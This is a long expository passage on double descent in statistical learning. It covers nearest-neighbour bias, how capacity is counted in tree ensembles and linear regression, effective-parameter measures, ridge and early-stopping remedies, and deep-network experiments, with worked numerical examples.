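The nearest neighbour of 1.4 is at 1, which is too far to the left. Adding the neighbour at 2 moves the average position to 1.5, much closer to the target, and this improvement outweighs the bias that averaging introduces. The third neighbour is too far away to help. At the training input 1, the nearest neighbour is at exactly that position, so every further neighbour increases the size of the bias.

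In Curth's simulations, neighbour-matching bias is by far the larger part, both for Friedman's function and for a linear function with ten features. Going from one neighbour to two increases bias at the training inputs and reduces it at new ones.

Bias can therefore make interpolation harmful even when the labels contain no noise. With σ = 0, the one-nearest-neighbour rule has zero in-sample error but positive error at new inputs, where Curth finds that an intermediate k does better. In the one-dimensional example, the squared error at 1.4 is 0.92 with one neighbour and 0.29 with two. More data would bring the nearest neighbour closer, but with five features, halving the typical distance takes about 32 times as many examples.

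## Is the second descent caused by the way capacity is counted?

The second descent is due partly to how capacity is counted. The errors in a double descent curve are real, but the shape of the curve depends on what the horizontal axis counts. Curth and colleagues argue that in the best-known experiments without neural networks, the parameter count combines two ways of enlarging a model, and that error turns down exactly where one replaces the other. Their case is strong for decision trees and boosting, where the experimenters chose the switching point, but weaker for linear regression, where the switch and the interpolation threshold are the same event. A study from August 2026 also found a peak in boosted trees without any switch.

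### More leaves, then more trees

Belkin and colleagues trained decision trees on 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A tree sorts examples into groups called leaves and stores one prediction for each leaf, so the number of leaves serves as its parameter count.

A tree cannot have more leaves than training examples, and it usually stops growing earlier because all the examples in each leaf have the same label. To extend the curve, Belkin and colleagues kept the trees at full size and averaged a growing number of them. The trees differed because each split considered only a random subset of the pixels. Belkin and colleagues acknowledge that capacity is "defined in this hybrid fashion".

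Curth and colleagues repeated the experiment but varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. With the number of trees fixed, test error either followed a U or fell and levelled off as leaves were added. With the number of leaves fixed, test error only fell as trees were added. Neither curve has a second descent. The double descent curve follows the first curve to its end as leaves are added, then continues along the second as trees are added.

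The peak therefore moves with the switch to averaging. When Curth and colleagues switched while the trees were smaller, the second descent began earlier, and switching early enough removed the peak.

Gradient boosting adds small trees one at a time and fits each to the errors that remain. Belkin and colleagues used trees with ten leaves and a learning rate of 0.85, so each new tree makes 85% of its proposed correction. They added trees until the training error was close to zero, then averaged independently boosted models. Curth and colleagues again found no second descent along either axis alone. Their results were similar on two other image collections, and when they counted misclassified images instead of measuring squared error.

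These two experiments are therefore poor evidence against the textbook U-shaped curve. Averaging more trees reduces variance, and statisticians already knew that adding trees rarely harms a random forest.

### The switch inside linear regression

The third experiment seems to have only one way to add parameters. Belkin and colleagues fitted a linear regression to random Fourier features, which are waves over the pixel values with random directions and frequencies. Past 10,000 features they used the minimum-norm solution. At the threshold the classifier had no predictive ability, but with many more features it beat the best model below the threshold.

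Curth and colleagues find two mechanisms here too. They prove that for p > n the minimum-norm solution gives the same predictions as ordinary least squares on all n principal components of the features. These components are the directions vₖ from the singular value decomposition. The proof is short. By the earlier formula for β̂, the prediction at an input x is

xᵀβ̂ = Σₖ (xᵀvₖ) · (uₖᵀy / sₖ), for k = 1, …, n.

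We can treat each xᵀvₖ as a new feature with coefficient uₖᵀy/sₖ. With n new features and n training examples, only one set of coefficients fits the labels exactly, so least squares on the new features gives that set. However large p becomes, the labels determine only these n coefficients, since the directions vₖ depend only on the inputs.

In the earlier example with two training inputs, the second component is at first just the second feature, and its coefficient is 10. Adding the third feature still leaves two components and two fitted coefficients, but it gives the regression a better set of directions. The second component now combines the last two features, and its coefficient is only 0.995.

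Curth and colleagues separated the two mechanisms using the earlier regressions on the k largest components. Error followed a U-shaped curve as they increased k with the number of extra raw features fixed, and it fell as they added raw features with k fixed. Stopping the increase in k early moved or removed the peak. Alternating between increasing k and adding raw features produced several peaks, some well past p = n.

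They conclude that the second descent is not inherently tied to the interpolation threshold. That is true of regressions that discard components, but plain least squares does not allow a choice of how many to keep. It uses as many components as the smaller of n and p, so the number stops growing at p = n, where the fit becomes exact. Moving the peak requires a different method. They also find that extra raw features raise the small singular values, which agrees with the singular-value mechanism, and they call the two accounts complementary.

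### Effective parameters at new inputs

If adding raw parameters can have such different effects, a better measure of complexity would depend on what the fitted model does. The classical effective number of parameters does this only at the training inputs, where it stays at n for every interpolating linear smoother. Curth and colleagues extend it to any set of m inputs x₁, …, xₘ:

p_eff = (n/m) Σⱼ Σᵢ sᵢ(xⱼ)².

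Here sᵢ(xⱼ) is the weight of the i-th training label in the prediction at xⱼ. Using the training inputs as the xⱼ gives the classical measure. In k-nearest-neighbour prediction, each of the k nearest labels has weight 1/k, so p_eff = n/k.

Averaging trees can lower p_eff at new inputs without changing it at the training inputs. Suppose every leaf holds one training example. A single tree then copies one label at any new input, so the squared weights sum to 1 and p_eff = n. If ten trees each copy a different label, their average gives each of those labels a weight of 1/10, so the squared weights sum to 1/10 and p_eff = n/10. At a training input, all ten trees copy that input's label, so p_eff is still n.

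For least squares, the count can exceed n because the weights can be large and of opposite sign. In the two-example regression, the prediction at the new input (1, 1) puts weights of 5.5 and −4.5 on the two labels, so p_eff = 101. With the third feature added, the weights at (1, 1, 1) are about 1.04 and −0.04, and p_eff is 2.2.

Curth and colleagues computed the count for all three MNIST experiments, on the task of telling zeros from other digits. At the test inputs, the count rose until the switch and fell afterwards. They then plotted test error against this count instead of the raw number of parameters. The models past the switch, which had formed the second descent, moved back to the left and lay along U-shaped curves.

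The weights in trees and boosting depend on the labels, so the count no longer gives the variance exactly. For these models, Curth and colleagues use the count to describe how much each one averages over training labels.

### Matching a model to least squares

Patil and colleagues propose a measure that needs no smoothing weights and so works for any predictor. They start from the model's optimism, its out-of-sample error minus its training error. For a correctly specified least squares regression on d normally distributed features, this equals

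σ² (d/n + d/(n − d − 1)).

A model's random-X degrees of freedom is the value of d, not necessarily a whole number, for which this expression equals the model's optimism. It is the size of an ordinary regression with the same optimism. This value always lies between 0 and n − 1.

The measure has two versions. The emergent version uses the real labels, so it includes bias. The intrinsic version uses pure noise for both training and testing, so it measures only the method's tendency to fit noise. For minimum-norm least squares, Patil and colleagues prove that in large samples the intrinsic version rises up to the threshold and falls beyond it. They also simulated the tree experiment with 2,000 training examples and 50 features. Once they began adding trees, both versions fell.

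We can calculate all these measures for the earlier regression with 100 training examples and 50 relevant features, where the signal strength is 1 and σ² = 0.25.

| Features p | p_eff at training inputs | p_eff at new inputs | Intrinsic degrees of freedom | Emergent degrees of freedom | Out-of-sample error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 34 | 25 | 54 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 50 | 102 | 50 | 50 | 0.505 |
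| 75 | 75 | 313 | 75 | 75 | 1.03 |
| 90 | 90 | 1,000 | 90 | 90 | 2.75 |
| 110 | 100 | 1,111 | 91 | 91 | 3.12 |
| 150 | 100 | 204 | 69 | 77 | 1.09 |
| 202 | 100 | 99 | 58 | 76 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 100 | 33 | 46 | 77 | 1.08 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 11 | 41 | 79 | 1.18 |

The measures differ for very large models. As p grows, p_eff at new inputs tends to zero because the predictions there shrink towards zero. The intrinsic degrees of freedom, however, cannot fall below about 0.38n for any interpolating linear smoother. Even if noise does not affect its predictions at new inputs, such a smoother has zero training error on pure noise and an error of at least σ² on fresh noise, and that gap counts as complexity. The emergent degrees of freedom fall to about 76 and then rise again because bias grows.

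With 25 features, the emergent value is more than twice the number of features. The 25 missing features act as extra noise, so the fit is more overoptimistic than a correctly specified regression of the same size.

### Extending the count to neural networks

Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, approximate a neural network's prediction as a weighted sum of training labels by following training step by step. Each step changes the network's parameters slightly, and a linear approximation gives the resulting change in any prediction. Under squared loss, that change is a weighted sum of the current training errors, each a label minus a prediction. Adding up all the steps expresses the final prediction as a weighted sum of labels plus a term from the random starting parameters.

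Jeffares and colleagues trained one-hidden-layer networks of increasing width to tell cats from dogs in small photographs, and the test error showed double descent. The effective number of parameters kept rising at the training inputs, but past the threshold it fell at the test inputs. The wider networks were therefore averaging over more labels when they predicted new images.

The approximation is accurate only if each training step is small. It also requires a gradient for every training and test example at every step, which is probably too much computation for very large networks. The derivation assumes a single output and squared loss. Because the labels influence the path of training, the weights depend on the labels, as they do for trees.

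*A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) reports that the second descent on MNIST begins exactly where the method of choosing starting weights changes, and that it may be an artefact of that change. Belkin and colleagues started each network below the threshold from the trained weights of a smaller one, and each network above it from random weights. But they also trained networks on MNIST with random starting weights at every size. The results varied more, but double descent was still clearly visible, so the change in starting weights cannot be the whole explanation.

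### Does a new axis explain the peak?

For a linear smoother, the effective number of parameters at new inputs is the variance in different units:

out-of-sample error = σ² + average squared bias + σ² p_eff/n.

Plotting error against p_eff therefore plots it against one of its own components. Between 50 features and the threshold, the example has no bias, so its error is exactly linear in p_eff, with slope σ²/n. Whatever the source of the variance, if it causes a peak in error, p_eff must peak too, so a plot of error against p_eff cannot show error rising and falling with that variance.

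The emergent degrees of freedom are tied even more closely to the error. An interpolating model has zero training error, so its optimism equals its out-of-sample error. For a given n and σ², a larger emergent value therefore means a larger error. Patil and colleagues first estimate prediction error, for instance by cross-validation, and then derive the degrees of freedom from it. The result is useful for comparing models on a common scale, but it cannot explain why one interpolating model predicts better than another.

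Curth and colleagues do have evidence that p_eff is more than a new label. It can be calculated without test labels, so predictions of test error based on it can be checked against those labels. They trained boosted models with various tree sizes and learning rates until the training error was nearly zero. Among these models, the one with the lowest p_eff at the test inputs also had the lowest test error. It did about as well as the best model that did not interpolate, which they had picked using the test labels.

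That rule can fail when bias matters. Among the interpolating models in the table, it would choose the one with 1,000 features, whose error is 1.18, over the one with 202 features, whose error is 1.00. A model that predicts nearly zero everywhere hardly responds to the labels, so it counts as simple under p_eff.

The new axis also does not put all the models on one curve. The regressions with 50 and 202 features have almost the same p_eff, 102 and 99, but errors of 0.505 and 1.00. The models below and above the threshold form separate U-shaped curves. On MNIST, Curth and colleagues similarly find a separate curve for each number of trees or extra features, and adding more of either lowers the whole curve. Patil and colleagues also find that the best predictor need not be the least complex. In one of their simulations, well-tuned ridge regression beat well-tuned nearest-neighbour prediction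 despite having many more emergent degrees of freedom.

Other measures of complexity have related problems. *The φ Curve* (2025) studies test error as a function of the length of the fitted coefficient vector, but this length does not determine the error either. In the large-sample formulas of Hastie and colleagues, with all relevant features in the model, a signal strength of 1 and σ² = 0.25, the squared length is 1.25 at p/n = 0.5 and again at about 1.45, but the test error is 0.50 at the first ratio and 1.12 at the second.

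*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* uses effective dimensionality, a count of the parameter directions that the data determine well. It reports that this count rises up to interpolation and then falls, both in a linear model and in ResNet-18, an image-recognition network. Curth and colleagues calculate that for linear regression without a penalty, a standard version of effective dimensionality stays at n past the interpolation threshold. So whether complexity falls depends on how it is measured. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* notes that some measures exclude double descent "by construction".

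Researchers disagree less about what large models do. Belkin and colleagues had already proposed that a larger set of candidate functions contains smoother ones that fit the data exactly, and that training tends to find them. They use "capacity" for the size of that set, while Curth and colleagues use "complexity" for the function that training selects from it. Both accounts can be right, because capacity can rise while complexity falls. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) likewise cautions that the parameter count may be a poor measure of complexity in nonlinear models.

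The raw curve still matters when choosing a model, because people choose the number of features, not p_eff. In the example, going from 75 features to 110 triples the error, whatever the horizontal axis measures. A better measure of complexity can make this increase less surprising, but it does not make the larger model safe to use.

### Boosted trees without a switch

*Double Descent in Gradient Boosting Decision Trees via Split-Candidate Scaling* (Kanoh, 2026) varies a single setting in boosted trees to test whether double descent requires a switch between two ways of adding parameters. Popular boosting programs first choose a limited set of thresholds at which a feature can be split, called split candidates, such as house ages of 10, 20 and 30 years. Kanoh varied only the number of candidates while keeping tree depth, the number of boosting rounds and the learning rate constant. The experiment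 did not average separate models.

The main experiment used trees with two levels of splits to predict California house prices from eight features, with 1,000 training examples. As the number of candidates increased, test error rose to a peak and then fell in all three programs Kanoh tested (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost).

The explanation resembles the one for linear regression. Every sequence of answers that leads to a leaf can be treated as a feature, equal to 1 for inputs that reach the leaf and 0 for all others. A boosted model is a weighted sum of these features, and more split candidates make more of them available. For two-question trees with M candidates spread evenly over eight original features, the number of independent features is at most about

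1 + M + 28(M/8)².

The 28 is the number of pairs of original features. This bound reaches 1,000, the number of training examples, at M = 47, or about six thresholds per feature. Kanoh finds the peak near this point, where the training error is already close to zero.

Kanoh also examined a matrix that records how often randomly built trees put two training examples in the same leaf. Near the peak, the rank of this matrix (its number of independent directions) approached the number of examples, and its smallest positive eigenvalue dropped by several orders of magnitude. The eigenvalue rose again with more candidates. A small eigenvalue here has the same role as a small singular value in linear regression.

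Kanoh tested two predictions of this account. Test error should peak at fewer candidates when the trees are deeper, because deeper trees combine more thresholds, and at more candidates when the training set is larger. Both predictions held. Swapping some of the training labels made the peak higher but left it at roughly the same number of candidates. A random forest, which averages labels without repeatedly correcting its errors, had no peak as the number of candidates grew.

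The pattern also appeared on all 18 other data sets in the study. With CatBoost's default settings, the median rise to the peak was 0.40 standard deviations of the label, and the median fall afterwards was 0.46. The location of the peak varied, partly because correlated features produce redundant groups. Kanoh checked this with kernel ridge regression, a related method that uses the same matrix of shared leaves. Its peak was on average 21 candidates from the predicted position. Shuffling each feature separately and replacing its values with distinct ranks reduced the average distance to 0.67.

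Kanoh ran an unusually large number of boosting rounds, up to a million, and no pronounced peak was visible early in training. Someone who stopped after far fewer rounds might not see one.

Kanoh's result shows that boosting can produce double descent without a change from boosting to averaging. Curth and colleagues' diagnosis of the 2019 experiment still holds, because the second descent in that experiment began at such a change. Their broader idea may also fit Kanoh's curve. After the peak, the rank of Kanoh's matrix stops growing while its weakest direction becomes stronger, much as extra features in linear regression improve a fixed number of components. This would probably reduce the effective number of parameters at new inputs, but Kanoh did not measure that number.

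## Under what conditions is the peak at new inputs absent?

The peak is absent when least squares cannot turn small label errors into large coefficients. Penalising large coefficients prevents this, as does stopping training early or discarding directions in which the data vary little. Choosing better features generally does not remove the peak if the labels are noisy and the fit is unregularised. Worked examples below without a named source are original calculations.

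### Three factors that must coincide

When a linear regression has at least as many examples as features, its prediction at a new input x₀ differs from that of the best linear model by

Σₖ (x₀ᵀvₖ)(uₖᵀe)/sₖ.

The vector e holds the part of each training label that the best linear model cannot fit. The singular value decomposition of the training data gives the singular values sₖ, the left singular vectors uₖ and the right singular vectors vₖ. *Double Descent Demystified* concludes that a peak needs three conditions to hold at once: some sₖ is small but not zero, e has a sizeable component along the matching uₖ, and the new input has a sizeable component along the matching vₖ. With more features than examples, the error also includes bias from directions that the training inputs miss, but this bias does not spike.

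The earlier regression on two examples shows the effect of each factor. The training inputs were (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), the noise was +1 and −1, and the fit predicted 10 instead of 0 at the new input (1, 1). If the noise is +1 on both examples, it has no component along the weak direction, and the prediction at (1, 1) is only 1. With the original noise but a new input of (1, 0.05), whose second feature is small like those of the training inputs, the prediction is 0.5. With the original noise but training inputs of (1, 1) and (1, −1), no singular value is small, and the prediction at (1, 1) is 1.

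The paper tests this on its three real data sets by increasing the number of training examples. It removes the small singular values by discarding all those below a cut-off. It removes the second factor by projecting the test inputs onto the directions in which the training inputs vary, and the third by fitting a linear model to the entire data set and replacing the labels with that model's predictions. Each change alone prevents double descent in all three data sets.

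Testing at the training inputs also prevents the peak, since they hardly vary along the weak directions.

Removing the label noise can remove both the peak and the second descent. In the running example with 100 training examples and 50 relevant features, if the labels contain no noise, the error at new inputs falls to zero at 50 features and stays there up to 100. Past 100 features, the minimum-norm solution underestimates the signal, and the error rises to 0.5 at 200 features and approaches 1 as more are added.

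### Ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty

Least squares divides the labels' component along each direction by sₖ. Ridge regression with penalty λ multiplies it by

sₖ/(sₖ² + λ)

instead. For large singular values the two are nearly equal. For small ones, the ridge factor tends to zero while 1/sₖ grows without limit. The ridge factor can never exceed 1/(2√λ), so no direction can amplify the noise by more than that. In the two-example regression, a penalty of 1 reduces the coefficient on the second feature from 10 to 0.196.

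Shrinkage also biases the fit, so the penalty has to balance the two kinds of error. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, solve this problem exactly for p independent standard normal features, a linear true function and normal noise of constant variance. For a given set of singular values, the expected error is

σ² + Σₖ [(r²/p)λ² + σ²sₖ²]/(sₖ² + λ)²,

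where r² is the squared length of the true coefficient vector. The sum runs over all p directions, and sₖ is zero for those the training inputs miss. The part with λ² in the numerator is the bias, and the part with sₖ² is the variance.

Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives λ = pσ²/r² in every direction, so the same penalty is best for all of them. At this penalty each term in the sum becomes σ²/(sₖ² + λ), which cannot exceed r²/p, so the total error never exceeds σ² + r², the error of predicting zero. An extra training example cannot lower any singular value, so it cannot raise any term. More data therefore never increases the expected error of optimally penalised ridge regression in this setting, for any true coefficients and any finite n and p.

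The same formula applies to the running example, with σ² = 0.25 and a total signal of 1. The ridge errors below use a large-sample approximation to the singular values. For p = 25, the omitted features count as extra noise.

| Features p | Best penalty λ | Error with the best penalty | Error with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 37.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 0.43 | 0.505 |
| 75 | 18.8 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
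| 100 | 25 | 0.64 | infinite |
| 110 | 27.5 | 0.68 | 3.12 |
| 150 | 37.5 | 0.79 | 1.09 |
| 202 | 50.5 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 400 | 100 | 1.06 | 1.08 |

With the best penalty, the test error curve is an ordinary U with no peak at the interpolation threshold, and going from 110 features to 202 no longer appears to help. The penalty makes little difference at 400 features, where the unpenalised fit is already far from its threshold.

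A penalty that is too small lowers the peak but does not remove it. With λ = 1, the error at 100 features is about 1.43, well above the errors at 50 and 202. Li and Sonthalia note that in the standard linear models, the peak shrinks but stays in the same place as the penalty rises towards its best value. In their own example with noisy inputs, however, the peak moves with the penalty.

Nakkiran and colleagues also prove that, with optimal regularisation, larger models are never worse if model size is the dimension of a random projection of the inputs. Each increase in dimension then captures more of the signal on average. The table does not contradict this, because its features past the fiftieth carry no signal. Optimal regularisation rules out the interpolation peak here, but it does not make those features useful.

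Without these assumptions, more data can increase test error even when the ridge penalty is tuned optimally. In a counterexample with two features, an input has only the first feature with probability 0.98, and its label is then always 1. Otherwise, it has only the second feature, and its label is +20 or −20 at random. Going from one training example to two raises the lowest achievable ridge error from below 8.157 to above 8.179. This happens because ridge regression applies the same penalty to both features, although the clean one needs little shrinkage and the noisy one needs a lot.

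"Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent" conjectures that, for normally distributed features of unequal variance, more data never raises test error if the best penalty is used for each number of examples. In an experiment with 15 features of variance 10 and 15 of variance 1, test error without a penalty peaks near 15 examples and again at 30. Tuning the penalty removes both peaks. The paper also proves that more data never raises test error if the penalty takes the covariance of the features into account. Unlabelled inputs could help estimate that covariance.

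### Early stopping and averaging

Gradient descent fits the strong directions first, so stopping early has much the same effect as a penalty. With n = 100 and p = 90, the smallest singular value is about 0.5. After 100 steps of size 0.25 from a start at zero, a direction with singular value 10 has converged, but the weakest direction has reached only 6% of its final slope, so it multiplies the noise by 0.12 instead of 2. The weakest direction needs about 4,800 steps to reach 95%.

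The peak does not form if training stops too early. Consistent with this, Kanoh found that boosted trees show no pronounced peak early in training. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* lists early stopping among the common practices under which double descent is no longer expected.

Averaging several models can also help, depending on how close each one is to its own threshold. In the running example at p = 100, a fit to all 100 examples has infinite expected error. If we split the data in half and fit a minimum-norm regression to each half, each fit has an error of about 1.00, because it has twice as many features as examples. Averaging their predictions lowers the error to 0.75. Tuned ridge regression has a lower error, 0.64.

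However, the split creates a new peak at p = 50, where each half has exactly as many examples as features. Both fits have infinite expected error there, and so does their average, whereas a single fit to all the data has its lowest error at this p. Averaging M independent fits divides their variance by M, which lowers a finite peak but cannot remove an infinite one.

### Principal component regression

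Principal component regression fits the labels using only the directions in which the training inputs vary most. In *No Double Descent in Principal Component Regression*, Gedon, Ribeiro and Schön (2024) find that this prevents the interpolation peak when the data have a low-dimensional structure. They assume a spiked covariance model, in which a few directions have high variance and all the others have the same low variance.

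The result depends on keeping few components while n and p grow. With 100 examples and 100 features, nearly all of variance 1, the smallest singular value of the data matrix is close to zero, but the largest ones are at least about √n + √p = 20. If the regression keeps five components, and no direction has a variance above 5, noise adds at most about 0.06σ² to the error at new inputs. The fit never uses the directions with small singular values, so it doesn't matter that p = n.

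Directions with high variance can still be hard to find. If the background variance is 1, a direction stands out only when its variance is above 1 + √(p/n) (Gedon et al.). A direction with variance 5 no longer stands out once there are 16 times as many features as examples. The principal components then carry no information about the true direction, and predictions that rely on it get worse without a spike at p = n. If every new feature measures the same hidden variables, the variance along these directions grows with p, so the problem may not arise.

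Other analyses of principal component regression do find double descent, including one cited by Bach (2023) in *High-dimensional analysis of double descent for linear regression with random projections*. The number of components explains the difference. As that number approaches n, the regression must eventually use weak directions, and Curth and colleagues proved that keeping all n components reproduces the minimum-norm solution. In a report published by NeurIPS (2019), a machine learning conference, a reviewer of a paper about how many components to use attributes the paper's double descent directly to letting all the dimensions grow together and measuring error on new inputs instead of the training data.

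### Why better features cannot remove the peak

All of these remedies change how the model fits the data. One might hope to keep the exact fit and choose features that have no weak directions. Holzmüller (2020), in *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression*, proves that this fails for a wide range of features. The noise must add at least

σ²p/(n + 1 − p) when p ≤ n,

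σ²n/(p + 1 − n) when p ≥ n

to the expected error at new inputs. At p = n, both bounds equal nσ². With 100 examples and σ² = 0.25, that is 25, compared with a total error of 1.25 for predicting zero.

Away from the threshold, the bound is close to the values for ordinary features. At 110 features, the bound is 2.27, while independent normal features give 2.78. At 200 features, the values are 0.248 and 0.253. Holzmüller also trained neural networks to produce 30 features that amplify noise as little as possible. The results support the hypothesis that no qualifying features do better than features spread evenly over a sphere, and even those have infinite expected error at p = n.

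The theorem covers unregularised least squares with independent examples, and it needs the following conditions:

- The labels have a noise variance of at least σ² at every input.
- The features have finite mean squares, and none is a linear combination of the others across the whole distribution.
- The training data almost surely have full rank, meaning as many independent directions as the smaller of n and p allows.

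The full-rank condition takes the most work to check. Holzmüller proves that it holds for polynomial features when the inputs have a probability density. It also holds for random Fourier features and for random neural networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh, as long as no single input value has positive probability. It can fail for ReLU networks, whose units are exactly linear over part of their range. The theorem then doesn't apply, but the peak can still occur. Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent with random ReLU features when the penalty was too small.

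An example shows why full rank matters. Suppose every input belongs to one of p equally common groups, and each feature is 1 for members of one group and 0 otherwise. Minimum-norm least squares predicts the average label in each group it has seen and zero in the others. The nonzero singular values are the square roots of the group sizes in the training data, so none is below 1. With 100 groups and 100 examples, noise adds only about 0.48σ² to the test error, far below the bound of 100σ². Some groups contain several examples and others none, so the training data do not have full rank. The model doesn't interpolate, because members of the same group can have different labels.

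### Extra peaks from the order of features

Holzmüller's bound implies high error near p = n, but it does not rule out further peaks at larger p, such as those that Chen and colleagues construct from p = n + 8 onwards. They point out that reordering the features of a single data set is enough to change the curve.

Suppose there are 100 examples and 400 independent features, 200 with a standard deviation of 1 and 200 with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the large features are added first, noise causes a peak in test error at p = 100. The noise's contribution to test error then falls to about σ² at p = 200, and adding the other features hardly changes it because their scale is so small.

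If the small features come first, the noise contribution again peaks at p = 100 and falls to about σ² at p = 200. The large features are added next, and the minimum-norm solution fits the data mainly with them. At p = 300 there are 100 large features, which can fit the data almost exactly on their own, and the noise contribution rises to tens of times σ². It falls back to about σ² at p = 400. Both orders end with the same model, but adding the small features first produces two peaks instead of one.

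Chen and colleagues create their rises differently, with their mixture of three normal distributions, which form narrow clusters at zero and at equal distances on either side. They can make the expected error rise by any amount because all n training examples might fall in the middle cluster while the new input falls outside it. The probability that all the training examples fall in the middle cluster is 1 in 3ⁿ, or about 1 in 3.5 billion with 20 examples. An experiment would therefore almost never show such a peak, even though the expected error has one. Chen and colleagues say that complicated curves are rare in practice outside deliberate constructions.

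### Three applied tests

*Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, the earlier study of reconstructing sea temperatures from a few sensors, supports these conditions well. Its 100 basic patterns act as parameters and the sensors as training examples. The 16 experiments combine four choices: careful or random sensor placement, measurement noise or none, maps with or without detail beyond the 100 patterns, and least squares or a ridge-type penalty.

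The penalty removed the error spike in every combination. Without it, a spike required both a nearly singular set of sensors and something the 100 patterns could not represent, either noise or the extra detail. These two conditions are among the three factors from linear regression, although here the sensor positions need not be random. Without noise or the extra detail, 100 sensors were enough for perfect reconstruction. Careful placement did not prevent the spike, which usually appeared near 100 sensors but sometimes earlier. The paper identifies equal numbers of sensors and patterns, a common choice in the field, as the worst choice and recommends using fewer sensors with a penalty.

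*Survival times.* The absence of a second descent can also be undesirable. In *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation*, Liu, Cai and Li (2025) studied neural networks that predict the time until an event such as death, when some people leave the study before the event happens. They trained four kinds of model at increasing widths on simulated data, without regularisation.

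| Model | Test loss after its first minimum |
|---|---|
| PC-Hazard | Rises to a peak, then clearly falls, but stays above the first minimum |
| DeepSurv | Rises sharply, then drifts down slightly to a much higher level |
| Nnet-Survival | Rises, levels off, then rises steeply |
| N-MTLR | Levels off, then rises |

The last two have no double descent because their loss never recovers. Liu and colleagues trace this to the training losses, which approach their lowest values only as the networks' outputs grow without limit. But they prove that all four models share this property, so it cannot by itself explain why only PC-Hazard's loss recovers. They suggest that PC-Hazard's loss flattens more evenly as the outputs grow. Their simulations illustrate this explanation but do not separate it from other possible causes. Choosing a model is simpler, since a smaller network had the lowest test loss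 in all four cases.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) forecast monthly US stock market returns in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*. They turn 15 economic variables into up to 12,000 random Fourier features and train on the most recent 12, 60 or 120 months. Without a penalty, test error peaks when the number of features equals the number of months, then falls. With a ridge penalty of 10⁹, test error has no peak and is lower than without the penalty at every ratio of features to months.

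The penalised model does better because its coefficients are practically zero, so it predicts the average return over the training months. This agrees with the formula of Nakkiran and colleagues, in which the best penalty, pσ²/r², becomes infinite as the signal r² goes to zero. Guo and colleagues prove the corresponding large-sample result for their model, which includes an intercept. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation on 12-month windows, they got the largest available value in 48% of months.

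Kelly and coauthors argued in 2024 that forecasts of this kind improve with complexity. Guo and colleagues found that even with 12,000 features and 12 months of data, the unpenalised model had slightly higher error than the historical average. They also replaced the features with blocks from randomly chosen periods, which destroys any link to the returns being forecast. The model trained on the real features had a Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, higher than only about 33% of those from the scrambled features. The second descent here comes from shrinking noise in the predictions, and it appears even though the features show no sign of forecasting returns.

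## Does double descent appear in deep networks and language models?

Deep networks show double descent most clearly when their training labels are noisy and training continues until they fit nearly all of those labels. Many networks in everyday use meet neither condition. Language models are usually even further from these conditions, because they train on most of their text only once. In recent experiments that repeated a small body of text many times, large language models overfitted. Adding parameters did not bring the error back down within the sizes tested, but much stronger regularisation did.

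### Effective model complexity

Linear regression reaches its interpolation threshold at p = n. A network's parameter count does not settle how many examples it can fit, because that also depends on how long it trains and how hard the labels are. In the 2019 paper *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran and colleagues therefore defined the effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure T as the largest number of examples that it can fit almost perfectly:

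EMC(T) = max { n : E[training error of T on n examples] ≤ ε }.

They set ε to 0.1 as a rule of thumb. The procedure includes the architecture, the optimiser and the number of training steps. Suppose a network can fit up to 30,000 images to this tolerance in 100 epochs and up to 60,000 in 1,000 epochs. With 50,000 training images, the network is below its threshold after 100 epochs and above it after 1,000.

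They hypothesize that any change that raises EMC lowers test error when EMC is well below or well above n, but can raise or lower it when EMC is close to n. This covers all three kinds of double descent, because a larger network or longer training raises EMC past n and extra examples raise n past EMC.

The hypothesis is hard to refute because it leaves open how far EMC must be from n. It also can't hold for every kind of model. In the running linear example with 100 training examples, EMC is roughly p, yet error rises from 202 features onwards. Nakkiran and colleagues limit their claim to neural networks and natural data, so the example does not contradict them, but it shows that a second descent need not continue indefinitely.

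### The 2019 experiments

Nakkiran and colleagues ran most of their experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They varied the width of two image networks, ResNet-18 and a simpler five-layer convolutional network. They trained the ResNets for 4,000 epochs, far longer than usual. To add 20% label noise, they gave each training image a random wrong label with probability 0.2, once, before training. They also trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to translate sentences.

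| Task and network | Added label noise | Peak over model size | Peak over training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10% to 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | none | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| Translation, transformer | none | yes | no |

With clean CIFAR-10 labels, the ResNets' test error levelled off around the threshold, and adding label noise turned this plateau into a peak. On CIFAR-100, test error peaked as model size increased, even without added noise. A peak over training time appeared only with added noise.

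Nakkiran and colleagues think noise matters because it makes the labels hard for the network to represent, whether or not they are random. They would expect the same curve if a fixed but scrambled rule had produced the wrong labels, even though an ideal predictor could work out that rule. Least squares can also produce a peak without random noise.

Adding label noise, training on more images, and randomly shifting and flipping the images each raised the threshold, the network size needed to fit the training data. Each change also moved the peak in test error towards larger networks.

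During training, the largest networks' error on noisy data fell, rose and fell again. Medium-sized networks, which could only just fit the data, improved and then got worse, and the smallest improved throughout. With 10% noise, the final error was sometimes lower than the first minimum, and in those cases stopping at the first rise would have given a worse network.

More training data could also make test performance worse. In German-to-English translation, going from 4,000 to 18,000 training sentences lowered test loss for most model sizes but moved the peak toward larger models. Some transformers therefore had higher test loss with 4.5 times as much data. On CIFAR-10, training on four times as many images made no improvement over a range of widths.

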